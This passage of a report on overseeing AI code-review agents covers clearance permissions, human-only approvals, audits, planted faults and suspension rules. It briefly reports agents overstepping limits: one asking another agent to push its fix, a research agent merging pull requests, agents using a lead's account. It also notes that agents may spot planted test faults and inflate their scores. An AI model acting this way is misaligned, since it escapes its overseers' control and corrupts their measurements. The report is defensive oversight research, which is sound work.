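The agent is equally accurate on help pages and refund code, but the company should stop reviewing the help pages it clears and keep reviewing the refund code. Skipping review of the help pages would still be the right choice if ten times as many were faulty. Reviewing the refund code is a less robust choice, because it would no longer be worthwhile if only one cleared change in 1,000 were faulty.

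### A separate permission to clear

A company can make clearance a separate operation. The agent may still comment on a change, but programs ignore its comments. To let a change skip review, the agent has to call a clearance tool, and the permission system allows or refuses that call. The system can check whether the agent may clear changes to the files involved, but it still can't check whether the code is ready.

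GitHub's file limits on Copilot's approvals work this way. Anthropic also sorts its code by risk, and Clinton reports that some entire codebases there always need human approval. The company has to maintain the list of files and rewrite every script that acts on a comment or label. Clinton doesn't compare incidents with and without such limits, so the main argument for them is that faults in some code would do more harm than faults in other code.

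A file's location is an imperfect guide to risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. Anthropic's review agents flagged the change, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone. A person should therefore review any file that isn't on a list.

Ordinary software should determine which files have changed. If the agent could make a change eligible for clearance by describing it as documentation, it would in effect set its own permissions. Anthropic accepts some of this risk at the planning stage, where a team may approve its own launch if Claude rates the risk as low. If that rating is wrong, the launch loses the security team's review. Anthropic allowed self-approval once it had gained confidence in Claude's ratings, but Clinton doesn't say how accurate they had to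 be.

### Flags without clearances

An agent can also be useful without the power to clear anything. With Anthropic's review agents, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the agents' findings as incorrect. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated checks would now catch about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Earlier checks missed those bugs, so the agents add something, but about two-thirds would presumably escape again. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells this kind of review.

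Each review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. Reviewing the 10,000 changes in the earlier example would cost $150,000 to $250,000 and save no reading time if people still read everything.

The wording of a flag can also matter. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or, if they thought the person might turn violent, contact the police. A biased AI system's recommendations swayed both groups, but descriptive flags from the same system did not. This favours a comment such as "no test covers a late answer from the bank" over "reject this change". But people who can easily set aside a wrong descriptive flag may also ignore a correct one.

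This control fails when people treat silence as a clearance, as the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. The agent could report the limits of its review, for example "read six files, did not test slow answers from the bank". That would show Tomas where to look, although a long list of completed checks might reassure him too much.

### Approvals that only people can give

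Separate accounts for Bashi AI's agents would have shown who submitted each approval but would not have stopped an agent's approval from counting. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews.

Manji therefore recommends listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which files. GitHub can then require approval from someone on that list. Agents could still review changes, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule, and only people could change the rule. Bashi AI had not tested this arrangement, and three days after the study period its agents were still using the lead's account.

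It also matters who records the decision, because an agent's own log is weak evidence that the agent had permission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. The firm's agent logs a confirmation from its own chat window and sends an attachment. The mail system records the delivery, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has none on file for that email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy, even if somebody did click "confirm".

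Requiring human approval can slow work down. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the approval rule took effect. Testing and workload changed in the same weeks, so the rule may explain only part of the increase. The control also can't stop a person from approving something just because an agent said to, so where no human decision is needed, the agent should approve under its own name.

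### A clearance for one exact version

Tomas's approval should cover only the code he was shown. A system can enforce this by tying each clearance to an exact version of the code and cancelling it when the code changes. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the permission to send an email specifies the recipient and a hash of the attachment. The hash changes if the file does, so the agent can't get approval for one file and send another.

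Bashi AI's records show that GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in less than three weeks. Only 26 came from new work added on top of the approved version. Another 29 came from updating a branch with colleagues' merged changes, and 51 followed a rewrite of the branch's history, which may or may not have altered the code. All but one of the 84 pull requests received a new approval before merging. One engineer said that reapproving unchanged edits took "close to zero effort".

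The company could keep an approval when the edited lines are the same, but colleagues' changes elsewhere can still break the approved code. For instance, someone might shorten a time limit that Mara's refund code depends on. A compromise is to rerun the tests on the combined version and ask a person only if the edited lines differ or a test fails.

A clearance can also go out of date even if the item hasn't changed. A supplier rated "low risk" in January may have new owners by June, so some clearances need an expiry date.

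A judgment can be wrong even when the versions match. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a hash can show that a record still matches the original, but not that its content is true. A recorded approval also doesn't show that the approver understood the consequences.

### Evidence that a fixed rule can test

Anthropic requires its review agents to write a proof of each problem they report, and Clinton says this has raised confidence in their findings. An agent can prove a flag with a test that anyone can run, such as one in which the refund code pays twice. "Looks ready" is harder to prove because it claims that the code has no faults at all, but the company can ask for narrower statements that software can test.

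| Statement | Test by a fixed rule | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only help pages changed | Compare the list of changed files | Whether the new text is correct |
| The required tests passed | Read the named test's result for this version | Faults that no test covers |
| A late answer from the bank does not cause a second payment | Run a test that delays the answer | Other ways of paying twice |
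| The change is ready | None | Any fault not covered above |

The rule has to use the right record. Bashi AI's merge script went wrong because it read a summary instead. Even the right record can mislead if a test passes by luck. An engineer at the company found a test that had passed in the automatic run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. For such tests, the rule could require several successful runs.

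A clearance rule should treat missing evidence separately from evidence for or against a claim. Zhao and colleagues sort claims into supported, contradicted and undecidable. A clearance rule could use the same categories and send undecidable cases to a person. Vercel's model instead treats missing evidence as evidence of safety when it rates a change as low risk because it found no sign of danger.

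Someone has to write and maintain each rule, and a rule catches only the faults its author thought of. The evidence for a clearance should come from a system that the agent can't edit, or the agent could produce that evidence itself.

### Judging before seeing the agent's view

The controls so far restrict agents and programs, whereas *cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested it on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals.

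Some participants saw the system's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each of the others had to do one of three things first: choose an answer, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Across these three groups, the extra step cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent. The steps did not differ significantly in their effect, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a short delay.

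Two later experiments isolated the effect of having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to assess defendants' guilt from witness statements, with an AI assessment that was wrong in the last of three cases. Dong Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios. Of the 240 recruited, 160 received AI advice, which was misleading in half the scenarios, and the rest worked without advice. The table shows how often people were right when the AI advice was wrong.

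| Experiment | Saw the advice at once | Final answer after a forcing step | Had seen no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 34% | 43% | 66% |
| Yan | 37% | 54% | Not significantly different from judging first |

In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, people who judged first gave good initial answers, but many abandoned them after seeing the wrong advice. The remaining difference, 43 versus 34 per cent, could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31 per cent of those who judged first were right in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The benefit lasted in Yan's experiment, perhaps because participants also had to choose a reason for their first answer, although Yan didn't test this.

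Forcing may make people less accurate when the advice is right. Across all meals, Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that when the system was right, accuracy was about 67 per cent with forcing and 72 per cent without, a difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the system is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The threshold would be lower for Mara's company, because missing a double payment does far more harm than questioning sound code.

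When the agent's suggestions were wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A gentler option is to show only part of the agent's explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that showing partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in two studies, with 264 and 210 participants.

The system could hide the agent's comments from Tomas until he had entered a verdict and named the riskiest part of the change. It would have to hide flags as well as clearances, because otherwise he could take the absence of a flag as a clearance. The system should also keep his first verdict. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party settle disagreements between a person and an AI system, which would stop Tomas from quietly replacing a correct first answer with the agent's wrong one.

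None of these experiments involved code review or participants with a backlog like Tomas's eleven other pull requests, and he could still type "approve" after opening one file.

### From silent to visible to binding

A company can also give an agent authority in stages. At first the agent records its verdicts without showing them to reviewers, and the company compares them with what the reviewers find. Next, reviewers see the verdicts, and in the last stage some clearances take effect automatically. Intercom tested its agents on past changes before trusting them, and Vercel ran an experiment before relying on automatic approval.

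The silent stage gives the cleanest comparison between the agent's judgments and the reviewers', because the agent's opinion can't influence them. Once reviewers see that opinion, their agreement may only mean they are following it. The visible stage can be riskier than it looks, since a comment that was formally only advisory still led Tomas to skim. For help pages, the company might do better to go straight from silent to binding and never show reviewers the agent's opinion.

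Anthropic starts a new review agent in what Clinton calls "shadow mode", in which a person must approve the agent's comments. This protects developers from bad comments, but it isn't fully silent because someone sees each comment before judging it. Anthropic's security team also tries to slip malicious changes past the agent.

The main drawback is delay. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent misses fewer than 10 per cent of faults, the company would need 29 faulty changes with no misses. If one change in 50 were faulty, collecting 29 would take about 1,450 changes, and reviewers would have to find any faults that the agent missed.

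A test result may also stop applying when the model changes. The agent that asked another agent to push its fix did so after an upgrade. A cautious company would return an upgraded agent to the silent stage, at least for clearances where a mistake would do more harm.

### One policy for the review agent

Mara's company could combine these controls in a short policy for its review agent.

| | Typo on a help page | Change to the login code | "Looks fine" in chat |
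|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent clear it? | Yes, through the clearance tool | No | No |
| What must software confirm? | Only help-page text changed, with no numbers, links or commands | Required tests passed on this version | Nothing, because programs ignore chat |
| Who decides? | The agent, under its own name | A person on the list for login code | The usual reviewer, as if nobody had asked |
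| When does the decision lapse? | When the text changes | When the edited lines change or a test fails | It never takes effect |

Suppose a developer corrects "recieve" to "receive". Software confirms that the change affects only help-page text, the agent clears that exact version, and the change merges without a human reviewer. The rule excludes changes to numbers because a small change to a fee could mislead customers. The agent can clear changes this way only after a silent trial on help pages, and people later recheck a sample of what it clears.

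For the login code, the agent can report problems but has no clearance tool. Before the agent's comments appear, the reviewer enters a first verdict and says what they tested. If the agent has flagged a problem and the reviewer still wants to approve, a second person decides.

Mara's refund change would follow the same route as the login code. Tomas might still miss the double payment, so the policy also requires a test of some behaviour that the existing tests don't cover. At Bashi AI, both engineers said that reviews mattered when they tested a change against something beyond the edited lines. For refunds, an obvious test is to delay the bank's response.

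### Advice in a chat window

The last column of the policy is the hardest to enforce. Suppose someone asks the agent in chat whether Mara's change is all right, and the agent replies "looks fine". The company can make every program ignore that reply, but Tomas may still remember it. If the company blocked the agent from discussing code under review, developers would lose useful warnings and could ask a different chatbot.

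The company could instruct the agent to answer such questions by saying what it has examined and adding that this isn't a review, but the instruction alone would not enforce this. Of 45 standing corrections that Bashi AI wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text and three had full technical enforcement. Text alone did not stop its research agent from merging pull requests.

A well-timed warning may help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people who talked to a chatbot that used manipulative techniques such as flattery and favouring a brand. People followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7 per cent of decisions without warnings, compared with 53.7 per cent when a second AI system showed a warning they could dismiss. Those who saw warnings were no better at reporting which messages were manipulative, so a warning can change what people do even if they don't notice the problem. A similar warning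 could appear beside "looks fine", but an honest mistake about code may be harder to resist than a sales pitch, and people may ignore a warning they see every day.

The company therefore can't fully gate informal advice while people can still read it. It has more control over what happens next, and can require Tomas to enter his own verdict and run a test regardless of what he has read in chat.

### When more gates mean less reading

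Critics of such policies argue that every extra gate makes people approve more automatically. The near-effortless second approvals at Bashi AI and the high share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users accept both fit that argument. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found cognitive forcing makes automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

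*AI Watchdog* also tested a warning that required a written reply. People then followed the chatbot in 63.0 per cent of decisions, which was neither significantly better than with no warning nor significantly worse than with the simple warning. Requiring a reply therefore had no detectable benefit, but the experiment does not show that it did harm. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies.

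A human step can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants chose whether to take a recommendation from an algorithm or another person. When they could adjust the recommendation, they were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm and felt more confident in the predictions they submitted, but those predictions were less accurate.

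These findings are a reason to limit how often a policy requires people to decide. They are less relevant to gates that software enforces without asking anyone, such as file limits and version checks. In the earlier example, people would review 10 refund changes each month instead of all 310 changes. But a lighter workload barely reduced rubber-stamping at Vercel, so Mara's company would still have to find out whether Tomas reads those 10.

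## Measuring wrong clearances by sampling and planted faults

The policy for Mara's company has people recheck a sample of the help-page changes that the agent clears. Without that recheck, the company would miss every wrong clearance that didn't cause an incident, a problem called verification bias. The recheck works best as a random audit, in which software draws the sample and someone fully checks each change without knowing that the agent cleared it.

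If people chose which items to check, they would miss the faults nobody suspects. Vercel puts an "Incorrect?" button beside its agent's risk labels, but developers press it only for labels they have read and doubted. Vercel's count of zero reverts also depends on someone noticing a fault.

### Keeping the auditor blind

Elastic, which makes search and security software, uses agents to investigate security alerts. An agent posts a verdict, a human analyst closes the case with a reason, and Elastic counts the verdict as correct if it matches that reason. By this measure, accuracy rose from 60 to 92 per cent after Elastic gave the agents more background, including analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases.

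Some of that improvement is probably real. But analysts used to ignore the agents' summaries, and now they read them and can close a case with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". If an analyst clicks it without investigating, a wrong verdict counts as correct. The agents may also have become better at predicting how analysts will close a case, whether or not the analysts are right.

Plesner and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2024 study of chest X-rays. According to the Radiological Society of North America, two radiologists classified the X-rays without seeing the AI system's output. One radiologist then graded how serious the missed findings were, without knowing whether the AI system or the original human report had missed them.

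To do the same, Mara's company would have to hide the agent's comments and mix cleared changes with others, since an auditor who received only cleared changes would know the agent had cleared them. The company should also write down beforehand what counts as a fault. Otherwise, auditors may disagree about whether a clumsy sentence on a help page makes the clearance wrong.

A strict auditor can make any agent look bad, so the audit also needs a human baseline. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of these changes. They also reviewed the original human fixes, which shows how often they would reject work that their projects had accepted. Reviewers earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which discourages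 careless auditing.

### What an audit measures

An audit of cleared items measures what share of them are faulty, not the agent's *miss rate*, which is the share of faulty items it clears. In the earlier example, the 90 per cent agent had a miss rate of 10 per cent, but only 0.2 per cent of the changes it cleared were faulty.

The two figures can differ far more than that. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI systems that separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The percentages below are calculated from its counts for the three largest studies.

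| Study | X-rays cleared as normal | Abnormal X-rays among them | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% | 33% |

These three systems would look about equal in an audit of cleared X-rays, although the one in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 0.3 per cent of the X-rays in that study were abnormal, so a system that cleared every X-ray would have been wrong 0.3 per cent of the time.

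The Russian miss rate is doubtful. Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed these counts from published accuracy figures, and the Russian counts imply that 45 per cent of the X-rays were abnormal, while their review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent. If the reconstruction counted as abnormal every X-ray that the system didn't clear, the true miss rate is higher.

A company needs both figures. It needs the share of clearances that are faulty to know how many faults are getting through now, and the miss rate to know how much the agent contributes and how many faults would get through if faults became more common.

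### How many items to check

Suppose a share r of all cleared items is faulty and auditors check n of them at random. Each item has a chance of 1 − r of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs a sample so large that a rate of r would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

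n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For a rate of 0.5 per cent, n is 598, assuming that auditors find every fault in the items they check. If they catch only 60 per cent of faults, a true rate of 0.5 per cent looks to them like 0.3 per cent, so the formula has to use 0.3 per cent.

| Rate to rule out | Auditors catch every fault | Auditors catch 60% | Auditors catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 600 items | About 1,000 | About 3,000 |
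| 0.1% | About 3,000 items | About 5,000 | About 15,000 |

The last column may be the realistic one if auditors tend to miss the same faults as the agent. The company can estimate the auditors' catch rate by slipping changes with known faults into the audit, preferably faults that the agent has cleared before.

Even a good agent's sample will often contain a fault. The 90 per cent agent is well within a limit of 0.5 per cent, but a sample of 598 of its clearances would include at least one fault about 70 per cent of the time. If one fault turns up, 598 items are too few to show whether the agent is within the limit, and the company would need about 950 items with no more than one fault. It should choose the sample size and the permitted number of faults in advance, because auditors who keep adding items until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad agent.

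Samples this large take time to collect. The agent clears 300 help-page changes a month, so auditing one in ten would take 20 months to reach 600. The company makes only ten refund changes a month, so even auditing all of them would take five years, which is another reason to leave refund code to people.

### Checking more where errors cost more

A company can audit some kinds of clearance more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose an agent at Mara's company closes 9,000 complaints about logging in and 1,000 about refunds. Auditors check 300 of each and find that the agent wrongly closed 3 of the login complaints and 12 of the refund complaints.

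Each audited login complaint represents 30 complaints, and each audited refund complaint represents 3⅓. The estimated total is therefore (3 × 30) + (12 × 3⅓) = 130 wrong closures out of 10,000, or 1.3 per cent. The unweighted rate of 15 out of 600, or 2.5 per cent, gives refund complaints too much weight.

The heavier sampling gives a more precise estimate for refunds, where mistakes are expensive. But it leaves the overall estimate sensitive to a few login complaints, since finding one more wrong closure among them would add 30 to the estimated total.

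### Audits in use

Some security companies borrow their audit rules from manufacturing, where inspectors accept or reject a batch of goods after checking a sample. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes such a system at the Swiss security company InfoGuard. Each week, software randomly selects AI-assisted security analyses for review against a compulsory checklist, choosing critical cases much more often than minor ones. A dashboard tracks the share reviewed and the share rejected, but Bortoluzzi doesn't publish either figure.

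MalcomVetter's *Introducing AQL (Acceptable Quality Limits) for Cybersecurity* gives more detail about Wirespeed, which automatically judges whether security alerts need action. In the example, reviewers check 20 verdicts from a batch of 100. The rule treats a wrong clearance as worse than a wrong flag. One missed intrusion fails the batch, and people then recheck all 100, but the batch can still pass with one serious but lesser error, such as a false alarm.

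A sample of 20 is weak protection for any single batch. It will include a batch's only missed intrusion just 20 per cent of the time, and a batch with five missed intrusions would still pass 32 per cent of the time. But the evidence builds up over many batches. Thirty clean samples amount to 600 checked verdicts, enough to rule out an average wrong-clearance rate of 0.5 per cent if the reviewers miss nothing. MalcomVetter gives no results either.

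*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes an agent that approves low-risk pull requests at the backup company Rewind. The agent first posted verdicts for a week without affecting merges, and Rewind required 90 per cent agreement with human reviewers before its approvals could count. When people have also reviewed changes the agent approved, they have agreed with it about 99 per cent of the time.

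This is weaker evidence than a blind audit, because the reviewers could see the verdict and the changes weren't a random sample. Even an agent that approves everything would reach high agreement when most changes are sound. Rewind plans to read a sample of the agent's comments every quarter, but the agent doesn't comment on faults it overlooks.

A clinic in Singapore checks every clearance. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes its pilot, which began in January 2025 and lets doctors act immediately on chest X-rays that an AI system classifies as normal. A radiologist still reports on every X-ray, usually by the next day. This saves no radiologist time, but it limits how long a wrong clearance can go unnoticed, and it is feasible at a clinic that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month.

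Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose an audit for the UK, where the law still requires a person to sign off each report. Radiologists would report on a random selection of the X-rays that AI had called normal. Hospitals already compare radiologists' reports to find discrepancies, but they couldn't do this for X-rays that no radiologist had read. The audit could also preserve radiologists' skills, because people who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

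### Planted faults

Real faults can be too rare for an audit to measure the miss rate quickly. OpenAI tests the safety of its auto-review system on partly synthetic data because its internal traffic contains too few unusual, dangerous cases. A company can likewise plant faults in code and count how many the agent clears.

If the agent clears 4 of 50 planted faults, its miss rate is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 19 per cent. Among 10,000 changes with 200 real faults, that rate would mean about 16 wrong clearances, with a range of 6 to 38. If the agent cleared 40 of 500 planted faults, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 11 per cent.

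These estimates hold only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Airports have faced this problem for more than 20 years with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The machine tells the screener when they find a projected threat and when they miss one, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Many countries require the method, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

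Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items, so the projected threats measured a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for projected threats, so a screener's score on projected threats probably overstates the share of real items they will find.

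Airports also use projection to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. Higher scores also made the test less informative, raising the number of projected threats needed for a minimally reliable comparison between screeners from 93 to 189.

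### Faults that are too easy

Some projected threats look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search 600 images from an airport, with and without the projected threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. But they estimate that without these odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

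The choice of bag mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. Planted faults in code could likewise make the detection rate look too high if the company put them all in short, tidy changes. The planted faults should also pass the existing tests, since the tests would stop any that didn't.

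An agent may also recognise that a fault was planted. If every test change comes from the same account or contains a textbook bug, the agent may examine it more carefully than ordinary work, and its score will be too high. It may also have seen a well-known bug and its solution during training. To check whether planted changes are recognisable, the company could ask another model to pick them out from a set that includes ordinary changes. If that model does better than chance, the agent might also be able to tell them apart.

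Faults from the company's own past are more realistic, but the agent must not be able to look up the fix in the project's history. Somebody eventually noticed these faults, so the test may still leave out the ones that are hardest to notice.

### Removing planted faults safely

At an airport, the projected bomb exists only in the image. When the screener reports it, the machine removes it from the image and the screener examines the bag again. Mara's company could similarly give the agent an altered copy of her change in its sandbox and leave the real change as it is. The copy could never reach customers, even if the agent cleared it.

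Software should keep a list of altered copies where the agent can't read it, and delete each copy after the agent gives its verdict. Mara's real change then goes through ordinary review. The agent's verdict can't count for the real change, because the agent may have flagged the planted fault and missed a real one.

This tests only the agent. To find out whether Tomas catches what the agent clears, someone has to submit a faulty change through the normal route, with a separate block to stop its release. For a similar reason, Buser and colleagues recommend that airports keep using covert tests, which cover the whole checkpoint, including bag searches and pat-downs, whereas projection measures only how well screeners read X-rays.

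### When to suspend clearance

Before seeing any results, the company should decide which ones would lead it to suspend the agent's authority, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad month afterward. Suppose auditors check 100 cleared help-page changes a month and find every fault in them. The table shows how often the agent's authority would be suspended in a given month under two possible rules.

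| True share of cleared changes that are faulty | Suspend after one fault | Suspend after two faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% |
| 5% | 99% | 96% |

The one-fault rule reacts faster but would suspend a good agent too often. Over a year, an agent with a rate of 0.2 per cent would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one suspension, compared with 19 per cent under the two-fault rule. The two-fault rule seems reasonable for help pages, but Wirespeed's stricter rule makes more sense for missed intrusions, where one mistake can be very expensive.

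A suspended agent can still comment, but people review everything it would have cleared. They should also recheck the changes it has cleared since the last satisfactory audit, as Wirespeed does with a failed batch.

InfoGuard also adjusts its sample size, taking larger samples after batches fail and smaller ones after a run of good results. Smaller samples save work but are slower to detect a decline. If Mara's company cut its monthly sample from 100 to 20 and kept the two-fault rule, an agent with a rate of 5 per cent would face suspension in 26 per cent of months instead of 96 per cent.

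Meta bases authority on a longer record. Adams and colleagues explain that many of its automated changes come from runbooks, standard instructions that tell an AI agent how to make one type of change. A runbook's changes can be merged without human review only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has low rates of reverts and human rejections, and has enough merged changes to judge it by. Meta can pause a runbook after an incident or block it permanently without stopping the others.

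This record leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and Adams and colleagues report no random recheck of the merged changes. A runbook could therefore keep a clean record for 60 days while introducing faults that people notice only later.

An agent needs to be tested again when its model is upgraded. Rewind's risk assessment includes the possibility of an upgrade making its agent's judgment worse without anyone noticing. While an upgraded agent is back in the silent stage, Mara's company could run the planted faults again and restore the agent's authority only if it missed no more than a preset number. With 50 faults, a rise from four misses to eight could be chance, so the company should also look at which faults the new model missed and the old one caught. Some of the faults should be new each time, in case someone has adjusted the agent's instructions to catch the old ones. The count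 towards 600 audited clearances then restarts from zero.
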